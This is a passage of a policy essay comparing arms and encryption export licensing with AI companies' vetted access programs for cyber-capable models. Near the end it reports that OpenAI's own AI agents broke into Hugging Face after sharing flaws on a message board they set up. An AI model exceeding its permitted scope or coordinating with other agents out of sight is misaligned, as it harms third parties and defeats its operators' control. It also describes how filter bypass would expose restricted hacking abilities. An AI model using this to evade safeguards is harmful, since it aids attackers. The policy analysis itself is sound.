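If the Ohio company wants to sell 200 valves to a repair shop in Norway, it applies to DDTC with the purchase order. The application names the shop, the final user, the intended use and every freight forwarder. It must be certified by an empowered official at the company, a US person with management authority who understands the export rules and can investigate any proposed sale. The official can refuse to sign without retaliation at work, which matters because the rest of the company usually wants the sale.

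The foreign buyer and user of significant military equipment, meaning items with substantial military utility, must also sign an end-user certificate promising not to resell the goods or move them to another country without American approval. DDTC can ask the buyer's government to sign too. Congress must be notified of large sales before DDTC can approve them.

The license lasts four years or until the company has shipped all 200 valves, whichever comes first, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles*. The company files details of each shipment with customs before the valves leave. The Norwegian shop needs the State Department's written approval to resell any of them to a company in Brazil.

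Longer projects can instead run under a technical assistance agreement, which covers continuing help or shared data, or a manufacturing license agreement, which lets a foreign company produce the item. Some transfers are exempt from licensing, such as spare parts worth up to $500 for a user whom DDTC has already approved. The exporter may not split orders to stay under $500 or make more than 24 such shipments to that user in a year. These conditions guard against smurfing, the repeated small purchases that undermined the limits on cold medicine.

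Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025) reports that license applications take 43 days on average, and those involving South Korea take 39. DDTC returned more than a quarter of the Korean applications without a decision because they were incomplete or it needed more information. It denied only three in three years, which is unsurprising for a close ally. A US official said the denials probably concerned plans to send the goods on to another country.

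### Blue Lantern

DDTC checks some foreign buyers through its Blue Lantern program. Officials may visit before approving a license, before shipment or after delivery. They confirm that the buyer exists, that it ordered the goods and that it is storing and using them as promised. DDTC uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose which transactions to examine.

In fiscal year 2025, DDTC began more than 390 checks in 82 countries, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the program's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. DDTC closed more than 350 cases, and 27 percent had unfavorable results. The year before, 123 of 341 cases, or 36 percent, had unfavorable results, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

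These percentages do not measure the share of American arms exports that are diverted, because DDTC aims many of its checks at suspicious transactions, and an unfavorable result before shipment may have prevented a diversion. The most common problem in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. Only four cases in 2024 involved an unauthorized transfer. The decline from 36 to 27 percent could reflect better compliance or a change in which transactions DDTC chose to check.

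There is also only about one check for every 65 applications, and an inspector cannot easily tell whether a foreign company has copied a drawing.

Governments that buy arms directly from the US government are monitored separately, and this monitoring also has gaps. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign partners in February 2025. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and could not show that it had checked most of the known incidents against the legal criteria for reporting.

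### Companies that report themselves

The State Department relies heavily on companies to report their own violations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Voluntary disclosures*, a company that does so may get a smaller penalty, while failing to report counts against it. The company should notify DDTC as soon as it discovers the violation and send a full account within 60 days. State Department figures show that DDTC receives more than 600 disclosures a year, including some it ordered companies to make. That is well above the number of Blue Lantern checks.

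In the largest case so far, the defense company RTX agreed in August 2024 to pay $200 million over 750 alleged violations, all of which it had reported itself. They included exports of classified items and cases of employees carrying controlled data to China, Russia, Iran and Lebanon, according to Export Compliance Daily's *RTX Gets Record $200M Penalty for Unauthorized Exports, Misclassifications* (2024). Breaking Defense's *State Department, RTX reach $200M settlement for export violations* describes the violations, which ran from 2017 to 2023, as largely inadvertent.

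According to RTX (2024), most of its violations occurred because companies it had acquired or merged with made mistakes about which rules applied to a product. If a company wrongly decides that a part is not on the munitions list, its staff can follow every procedure for an ordinary product and still break the law each time they send a drawing of it abroad.

*U.S. Department of State Concludes $200 Million Settlement Resolving Export Violations* (2024) explains that RTX could spend half of the penalty on improving its own compliance. RTX also had to engage an outside compliance officer for at least two years and submit to an external audit. With annual sales of about $70 billion, the company could afford the penalty. That may be sensible, since a ruinous penalty would discourage other companies from reporting their own violations. But self-reporting works best for honest mistakes by companies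 that want to keep exporting. An employee who illegally sells a technical drawing will not report it, and the employer may never find out.

### The satellite dispute

The most familiar complaint about the burden of the ITAR comes from satellite makers. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Engineers from Loral and another American company, Hughes, helped review the failure, and a congressional committee later concluded that their advice could improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites from Commerce Department control to the munitions list in March 1999.

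The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, said the American share of satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. It estimated that American manufacturers lost $21 billion in revenue from 1999 to 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In a government survey published in 2007, companies attributed about $2.35 billion in lost sales to the ITAR over four years, or roughly $600 million a year. Even the lower figure depends on companies' own explanations of why they lost sales.

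The fall in market share is weak evidence because it started four years before the rules changed. American sales were also unusually high in the late 1990s because American companies were building the Iridium and Globalstar satellite telephone networks, both of which went bankrupt. Telecommunications investment then collapsed. Buyers ordered only a couple of dozen large satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could change any country's share considerably.

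Better evidence comes from Alcatel, a French company that began selling satellites without American parts, which it advertised as "ITAR-free" and which buyers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets. There was little reason to make such satellites except to avoid the American rules, so the rules must have shifted at least some of the lost business to foreign suppliers. But these satellites remained a small part of the market, and Alcatel's successor dropped the label by 2013 after some of the parts turned out to be American and controlled.

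Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control in 2014, although exports to China remained banned. Later sales are a poor measure of how much the ITAR had hurt American manufacturers, because demand for large communications satellites soon fell and SpaceX began building thousands of small ones for itself. The ITAR probably did hurt the industry, but the evidence fits lost sales of hundreds of millions of dollars a year better than billions.

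### Trusted users under AUKUS

Since September 2024, approved companies in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have been able to exchange many defense articles and services without a license or an end-user certificate. The exemption applies to these close allies as members of AUKUS, their security partnership. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) made the exemption final in December 2025.

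An Australian or British company becomes an Authorized User by agreeing to compliance terms and passing a review involving its own government. More than 700 entities had done so by the end of 2025. American companies qualify if they are registered with DDTC and eligible for licenses. The exporter must check the current list of users before each transfer. Sending the item on to a fourth country still requires separate authorization.

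The exemption does not cover items on the Excluded Technology List, including many missile technologies, which still require licenses. The department reviewed three months of license requests for Australia and Britain and found that the list would exclude about 18 percent of them. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days, well under half the usual time.

Some companies apparently kept applying for licenses they did not need. In February 2026 American and Australian officials exchanged letters encouraging companies to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026). The companies' caution is understandable, because a license means the government has approved the transaction, while a company using an exemption must decide for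 itself whether it meets every condition and may pay a penalty if it is wrong.

### Permission for a particular test

An arms license covers a named buyer and a stated use. A license for a cyber-capable model could similarly name the system a security engineer may test, and require the owner's written consent in place of a purchase order. This would provide evidence that the owner agreed to the test, which can't be determined from the exploit alone. An engineer could still forge the consent, so someone would have to contact the owner, at least for riskier jobs.

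Six weeks is too long to wait when attackers may already be using a flaw. Under a system modeled on the AUKUS arrangement, security companies could be vetted once and then start most jobs immediately, provided they record the system owner's consent. Prior approval could then be limited to a short list of targets, such as power station control systems. The companies would need clear rules about which jobs the list covered, or they would ask for permission every time, as some arms exporters did.

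Self-reporting would be useful too, since a security company may notice a stolen password or a dishonest employee before the AI provider does. The company will be more willing to report the problem if doing so does not automatically end its access. A large company that depends on the model has much more reason to cooperate than a freelancer who can open an account elsewhere.

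## Export controls on encryption and intrusion software

Until the end of 1996, American companies needed a State Department license to export strong encryption software, the same kind they needed to export missile parts. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the government wanted to keep reading foreign messages. But anyone could copy the software for free, so encryption is a closer precedent for AI models than drugs, pathogens or most arms are. Tools for breaking into computers are just as easy to copy, and the Commerce Department has required licenses for some exports of them since 2022.

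### Encryption as a munition

Companies could export weak encryption fairly easily. Products for foreign customers typically used 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, took three and a half hours to find one by trying keys on about 250 workstations.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program with strong encryption. Others posted it on the internet, and people abroad were soon using it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules covered source code on a disk but not the same code in a book, so PGP's supporters exported later versions legally by printing the code, shipping the books to Europe and scanning them there.

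The controls had more effect on large companies. Netscape, for example, offered a browser with strong encryption to Americans and a weaker one to everyone else. A determined user abroad could get PGP, but most people used whatever came with their browser. The weak encryption outlasted the rule, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using export-grade keys.

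### Bernstein's four pages of code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle whose source code filled less than four printed pages. He asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. The department said he needed one for the code, for his instructions in English and for an academic paper on the method, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. He sued in 1995.

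In December 1996 President Clinton transferred control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, but exporters still needed a license. Posting encryption code online counted as an export if foreigners could download it. Officials judged each application by whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer the case to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision.

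In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held, two to one, that these rules violated the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring permission to publish it was therefore a prior restraint on speech. The majority found the rules unconstitutional because officials had unlimited discretion and applicants had no firm deadline for a decision and no access to a court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine.

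The ruling was narrow, since the majority said that much software surely isn't expressive and left object code for another case. It also lost its force as precedent when the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel. According to *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Brausch, 2016), the government loosened the rules before that hearing, and a lower court ruled against Bernstein in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue. By then, a government lawyer had told the court that the government would not enforce several parts of the new rules, as Bernstein recounts in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003).

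Another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The weights of an AI model would probably get less protection than Snuffle, since they are billions of numbers that nobody reads as text. Even so, a licensing rule for publishing weights would be much easier to defend if it had clear criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal in court.

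### From permission to notice

In 2000, the government mostly replaced the requirement to get permission with a requirement to give notice. According to a 2002 account on Politech, a mailing list on technology and politics, cryptographers had to send their software to the National Security Agency before showing it to foreigners, but had to wait for approval only if the source code wasn't public.

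Today a company can classify most ordinary encryption products itself and send the Commerce Department a yearly report. For more sensitive products, it must submit technical details and usually wait 30 days. The main exception, ENC, also divides foreign government users into "less sensitive" ones, such as public libraries and weather services, and "more sensitive" ones, such as intelligence agencies, police and armed forces (Federal Register, 2022).

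The government gave up its limits on key length and its veto over most private sales. It still learns what many companies are selling, and it still requires licenses for embargoed countries and for sales of the most sensitive products to many foreign governments. These controls are much weaker, but they don't depend on keeping encryption scarce. Licensing for an AI model may be reduced to something similar once equally capable models are widely available.

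### The 2013 agreement and the 2015 draft

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries, including the United States and Russia, that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to control and then write them into their own laws. In 2013 the group added tools connected with intrusion software, which evades a computer's defenses to take data or change how its programs run. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* explains that the targets included a kind of spyware also called "state trojans".

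The agreement controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it. It did not control intrusion software itself, so exploits were not covered. The controls were aimed at companies that sell spyware systems to governments, but security researchers use similar tools and share the same know-how.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed an American version in May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exemptions. By default, BIS would have refused licenses for items that could use zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It could also have demanded the applicant's source code.

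Under the draft, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's software could have sent the company her exploit, but she might have needed a license to explain privately how she developed it. She might also have needed one to discuss it with a foreign colleague in her own office. The flaw would have stayed open while she waited. BIS received almost 300 comments, and many commenters argued that the draft covered too much and could cripple legitimate research.

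The United States went back to Wassenaar and negotiated three changes, which the group published in December 2017. The most important change exempted know-how exchanged with those responsible for getting a flaw fixed (vulnerability disclosure) or those dealing with an attack (cyber incident response). The other two narrowed the description of the controlled tools and excluded software that only provides basic updates. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

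### How License Exception ACE sorts users

The 2022 rule requires a license for the listed tools and know-how, but an exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), covers most transactions. The exporter decides whether a transaction qualifies and does not have to apply for approval. The version in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* treats intrusion tools this way, with country examples.

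| Destination | Most private users | Banks, insurers, medical institutions, US subsidiaries | Government users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in a restricted group (Germany) | ACE | ACE | ACE |
| Weapons-proliferation concerns only (Israel) | ACE | ACE | License, with narrow exceptions |
| National security concerns or arms embargo (China) | License, except for disclosure or incident response | ACE | License |
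| Embargoed or terrorism-related (Cuba) | License | License | License |

ACE is never available if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

The line between private and government users is not always obvious. A utility counts as a government user if a foreign government owns 25 percent of its voting shares, but a state-owned bank can still count as a bank. Anyone acting on a government's behalf also counts as a government user. One company objected that it would have to check the affiliations of every freelance researcher it worked with. BIS kept the requirement because governments could otherwise obtain the tools through a private intermediary.

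### One exploit, two recipients

Suppose an American security company has an exploit for a flaw in a common router, an unpublished guide to how the company developed it, and a tool that delivers the exploit to a router and sends it commands. A private researcher in Israel asks for all three.

The company doesn't need ACE to send the exploit, because BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that an exploit is not a controlled cybersecurity item. The guide and the tool are controlled, but ACE covers both. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) placed Israel in the groups for proliferation concerns, where private users qualify for ACE. The company must still make sure that the researcher isn't working for a government and has given it no reason to suspect a break-in.

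Israel's defense ministry then makes the same request. The exploit is still outside the Commerce controls, although the State Department's munitions list can cover exploits for military use. The company now needs a license for the tool. It also needs one for the guide, unless the ministry is responsible for getting the flaw fixed and wants the guide for that purpose. But Israel's national incident response team could receive the tool under ACE to deal with an attack.

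If the researcher were in China, the company would need a license for the tool and the guide unless the researcher was helping to fix the flaw or respond to an attack, or worked for a favored user such as a bank. If the company ran the tool from its own server in the United States to test a foreign client's network, BIS would not consider that an export. A central question in the dispute over the June 2026 order was whether the same reasoning applies to a hosted AI model.

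The exploit is the least controlled of the three, although it is the item an attacker could use most directly. This makes sense for a rule aimed at companies that sell spyware systems, and it spares researchers a lot of paperwork. The rule is less suitable for AI, because a model that can write exploits and run an attack may replace both the guide and the tool.

It is also unclear which models the existing entries cover. They apply to software "specially designed or modified" to create, deliver or control intrusion software. A general-purpose model that writes exploits because it is good at programming probably falls outside that description, but a version trained for security work is more likely to fit it.

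### Use, cost and the spyware trade

BIS expected the rule to produce 170 license applications a year, each taking 29.6 minutes at $30 an hour, for a total national cost of $2,520 a year. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but according to the Federal Register, nobody offered a better figure. The commenter was surely right, because the calculation covers only the time to submit an application. Most of the cost probably comes from working out whether ACE applies, including for transactions that turn out not to need a license. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a law firm's analysis, describes ACE as so dependent on the facts that it would be useful for only a narrow subset of exports.

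These are forecasts. License counts would not fully measure use either, because companies that rely on ACE don't file applications.

Exporters could also have avoided ACE's conditions by adding encryption to a hacking tool, because a tool with working encryption generally falls under the encryption rules instead. BIS closed this gap in 2022 by giving the ENC exception the same ban on knowingly helping a break-in.

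Italy and Germany have both used the 2013 control against spyware companies in their jurisdiction. Italy had given Hacking Team, a spyware maker in Milan, a general license to export to many countries, but withdrew it in 2016 after a leak exposed the company's customers. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a license. Neither case shows that the spyware trade as a whole shrank. A government can also license sales to abusive customers, as Italy did at first.

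### Published software and open models

The Commerce rules exempt software and know-how published without restrictions on passing them on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exemption to First Amendment values. Oddly, under the 2015 draft, the exemption would have let the researcher in Texas post her explanation for everyone, including criminals, without a license, but she might have needed one to send it privately to the company that could fix the flaw.

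The exemption matters to AI because a developer can generally publish a model's weights without an export license, even if people in China download them. If the Commerce Department put the same weights under export controls, the developer could need a license to send them privately to one trusted company in France. A program that let only vetted users download the weights, and forbade them to share copies, would probably not count as publication either, so the developer would face stricter export rules than if it had released the weights to everyone.

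The department could narrow the exemption, as it did for encryption in 1996. The Bernstein case was partly about that change, and published encryption software still has to meet some extra conditions. The department has been more cautious with AI. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, would have controlled the weights of the most advanced models but exempted published weights. A stricter rule would invite another First Amendment case. It could also restrict only future releases, because people who had already downloaded a model would keep their copies, as PGP's users did.

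## Vetted access programs run by AI companies

AI companies license their users by contract, which requires no statute or agency. They check applicants, give approved accounts a more permissive service and can revoke it later. In April 2026 OpenAI began to focus less on limiting what its models do and more on verifying who gets their most sensitive abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic and Google also run vetted access programs.

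### Three levels of GPT-5.5

OpenAI's program is called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, May 2026) described three levels of access and compared them using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites.

At the default level, GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit for the flaw but offered to write a scanner for vulnerable versions. A verified defender who made the same request got a working exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but GPT-5.5 still would not run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI previewed for people protecting critical infrastructure, wrote a program to attack the named website and tested it by taking over a practice server.

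To judge whether a system's owner had consented to testing, OpenAI relied on its earlier check of the customer and on the customer's promise to test only systems they owned or had permission to test. Verified defenders still could not get help with stealing passwords, hiding inside a network, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Users who passed the extra vetting therefore gained more in permission than in capability.

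### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Separate screening software may block a request before an OpenAI model answers, or the model may decline it because of its training. In August OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, while Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to decline less often.

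OpenAI measured the difference with requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with the screening on and 2 percent through Blue, which was meant for other jobs, such as analyzing malware. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95 percent.

One of OpenAI's test requests asked for a tool that gets around the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts cookies saved by the Chrome browser. A thief can use stolen cookies to enter someone's accounts without a password. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused. A company testing its own defenses may need such a tool, but at this level of access OpenAI depends heavily on the customer's honesty.

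GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised its rating of the model's hacking ability from High to Critical on its own scale. The model scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, up from 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, had scored 42.4 percent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. If OpenAI ran the tests the same way, ordinary customers can already use a model with most of GPT-6 Cyber's skill, though with safeguards.

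These were the arrangements that OpenAI listed at the end of November 2026.

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
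| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

A Blue member who wants fewer refusals therefore has to give up the newest models.

### Joining Daybreak

Individual applicants must be adults with paid accounts. They show government identification to Persona, an outside verification company, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their devices, according to Biometric Update. They must sign in with a physical security key, which a fake login page cannot copy. A member who removes the key can lose access and must then verify again. Individuals can generally apply only for Blue, and OpenAI does not offer the program in every region.

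Persona verifies the organization, and OpenAI then decides whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. After approval, an administrator must turn on access for particular staff or projects. Red also requires a single company login. By default, the GPT-6 Cyber API accepts requests only from IP addresses the organization has registered, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

Some customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep their requests. Daybreak membership does not include it. Customers who have it must generally set up an additional system, Private Safety Processing, before using GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

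Members may not resell their access or build it into a product for their own customers. Organizations that buy through Amazon's cloud service still need OpenAI's approval. Security vendors can join a separate partner program and use the models in what they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Axios reported that the program's members included Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM by August. The vendors' customers benefit from the model without going through OpenAI's vetting, much as patients get a scheduled drug without registering with the DEA.

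### Glasswing, Mythos and Fable

Anthropic started with a much shorter list, giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing in April 2026. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to find software flaws first. In June it added about 150 more organizations, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

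Anthropic then released the same class of model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public but blocked cyber work that could serve either attackers or defenders, while Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members. The versions differ in their safeguards rather than their underlying abilities, so a user who got past Fable 5's filters would reach the abilities that Anthropic had tried to reserve for vetted organizations.

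Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) introduced a service that let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers could not give the model instructions, so they could not ask it to turn a flaw into an exploit. The arrangement suits a company that only wants its software repaired much better than it suits a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission. Because a list of unpatched flaws is also useful to an attacker, Anthropic limits the scans to code the customer owns.

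### Anthropic's verification program

Security professionals outside Glasswing can apply to a separate scheme. Until October, it covered only Anthropic's models other than Mythos. The company then added Mythos and divided access into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the terms as of early December.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
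|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

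Every tier includes Mythos 5.2. In April, Anthropic had limited Mythos to a few dozen organizations. Eight months later, a bug hunter with a passport and a paid account could apply for a newer version and expect an answer in two days. Anthropic's restrictions now apply mostly to tasks. In every tier, it still prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. Anthropic (2026) told an applicant in September that it would also keep blocking ransomware development.

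Security engineers have no state license, and the application for Red Team Access partly solves this problem by asking for other evidence. A testing firm can offer accreditation from a professional body or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, public information about its services, and a recent contract, report or client reference. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These requirements are sensible proxies for competence and a legitimate business, though a new firm will struggle to meet them.

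Members must also have security controls that match their tier, which for Red Team Access include organization-controlled devices and background checks on staff. If an organization using Anthropic's API exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 people, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. Work for outside clients needs separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet accept products whose customers can instruct the model themselves.

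Anthropic also considers where an organization operates and whom it serves. In October the company said it weighs the risk that someone could compel an organization to hand over its access, and takes more care with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

By default, Anthropic keeps members' data so that it can look for misuse. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support human review of automated warnings, so only organizations with an exemption from data retention can use the program there. This is awkward because Anthropic is least able to inspect those organizations' requests.

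Google's arrangement is simpler, at least in outline. According to Shao, its Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most capable models, without the cyber safeguards.

### What the users found

By late May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Confirming the flaws, reporting them to the software's maintainers and waiting for patches now took longer than finding them. The security gain is therefore smaller than the number of discoveries suggests, and attackers who stole the list could exploit any flaw not yet patched.

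OpenAI's best-documented results come from its own researchers, so they show what the models can do rather than what vetted customers did with them. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in the part of Chrome that runs website code. An attacker could have combined them to get past one of the browser's internal barriers, and Google issued a fix. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, and its maker, Mozilla, released fixes. The chief technology officer of one customer, the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not solved after weeks of occasional effort.

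It is less clear how much of this required a restricted model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reports that Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. One extra success in ten attempts is weak evidence of any difference between the models, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better on individual expert tasks.

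OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos. Glasswing therefore gave its members a short head start over other leading companies' models, but a longer one over attackers if GPT-5.5's safeguards held.

### Faults in the programs

OpenAI discovered a technical fault in its identity checks and removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts. It apologized and invited the owners to reapply, without promising to readmit them. OpenAI did not say how many accounts lost access or whether any belonged to people it should have rejected. Such a mistake is easier to correct in a hosted service than in drug registration, because the company can withdraw access at once.

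In a separate incident that involved no outside user, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two OpenAI employees said in August that the agents had set up a message board and shared flaws they had found, which helped them get in. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. Vetting customers would not prevent this kind of failure, because the agents exceeded their limits while OpenAI itself was running them. OpenAI has since encouraged Daybreak members to have software review risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training that model to stay within the scope a researcher sets.

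The more common complaint is that the safeguards block legitimate work. Both companies warn approved members that they will still run into refusals and ask them to report mistaken ones.

### The programs as licensing regimes

The programs have some version of all five parts of a licensing regime. Each company decides which models to restrict, vets their users, keeps the models on its own or a partner's servers, usually keeps records, and can close accounts. Custody is stronger than in the pathogen regime, where a staff member can take a tiny amount of a culture out of the lab.

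The list of restricted models is weaker because the companies publish no clear criteria for it. OpenAI's ratings alone do not determine which models are restricted. Ordinary customers can use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical, while only Red members can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rates High. This is presumably because the models differ in how readily they refuse requests, but OpenAI has not published a refusal rate or test score that would move a model from one tier to another, so applicants can see the current table but cannot predict how it will change.

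The companies also have no common registry. An organization that Anthropic removes for misuse can apply to OpenAI or Google, and no rule requires Anthropic to warn them. The DEA requires registrants to report thefts of controlled substances, but no similar rule covers stolen cyber accounts. The companies publish target times for decisions but, unlike the select agent program, do not publish how many applicants they reject or members they remove.

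The programs have no equivalent to the DEA's hearings. A rejected applicant to Anthropic can reapply after seven days, and the company may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Private companies may ordinarily choose their customers, but these decisions increasingly determine who can do certain security work.

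OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier model, to government institutes in the United States and Britain to test its abilities and safeguards, but those tests do not check whom the company admits. The companies also earn money from the people they vet. Shao describes security as an important way for OpenAI to sell more to businesses, and cites a forecast that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity will nearly double this year to $51.3 billion. OpenAI says that a purchase does not guarantee access, which is a good rule, but nobody outside the company can confirm that OpenAI follows it.

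### The people left out

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting access gives defenders a useful head start, but objects that it favors companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts. Those companies depend on open-source software whose maintainers often have no security budget. When an approved company uses a powerful model to look for flaws in that software, the maintainers receive the reports and have to write the patches.

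The companies have responded mainly with money. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source projects, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for essential services. Credits cover use of the models but not the time volunteers spend confirming and patching flaws, which is now the slow part.

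Independent maintainers can now join Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, but they can still complain that their access is limited. The complaint is stronger against OpenAI, because Blue membership doesn't reduce refusals on its newest models. At both companies, an individual who needs to develop exploits generally has to join an approved organization, however good their record.

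## The June 2026 export order and government approval of users

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use its two newest models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Before the order, AI companies had vetted users under their own rules. The government withdrew the order after 18 days, but by then officials were also approving customers for OpenAI's next model.

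### From a voluntary framework to a license

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It calls for a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to choose those partners with officials. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details.

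Nothing in that section of the executive order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore still require a license under export law, and did so ten days later.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on June 9. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

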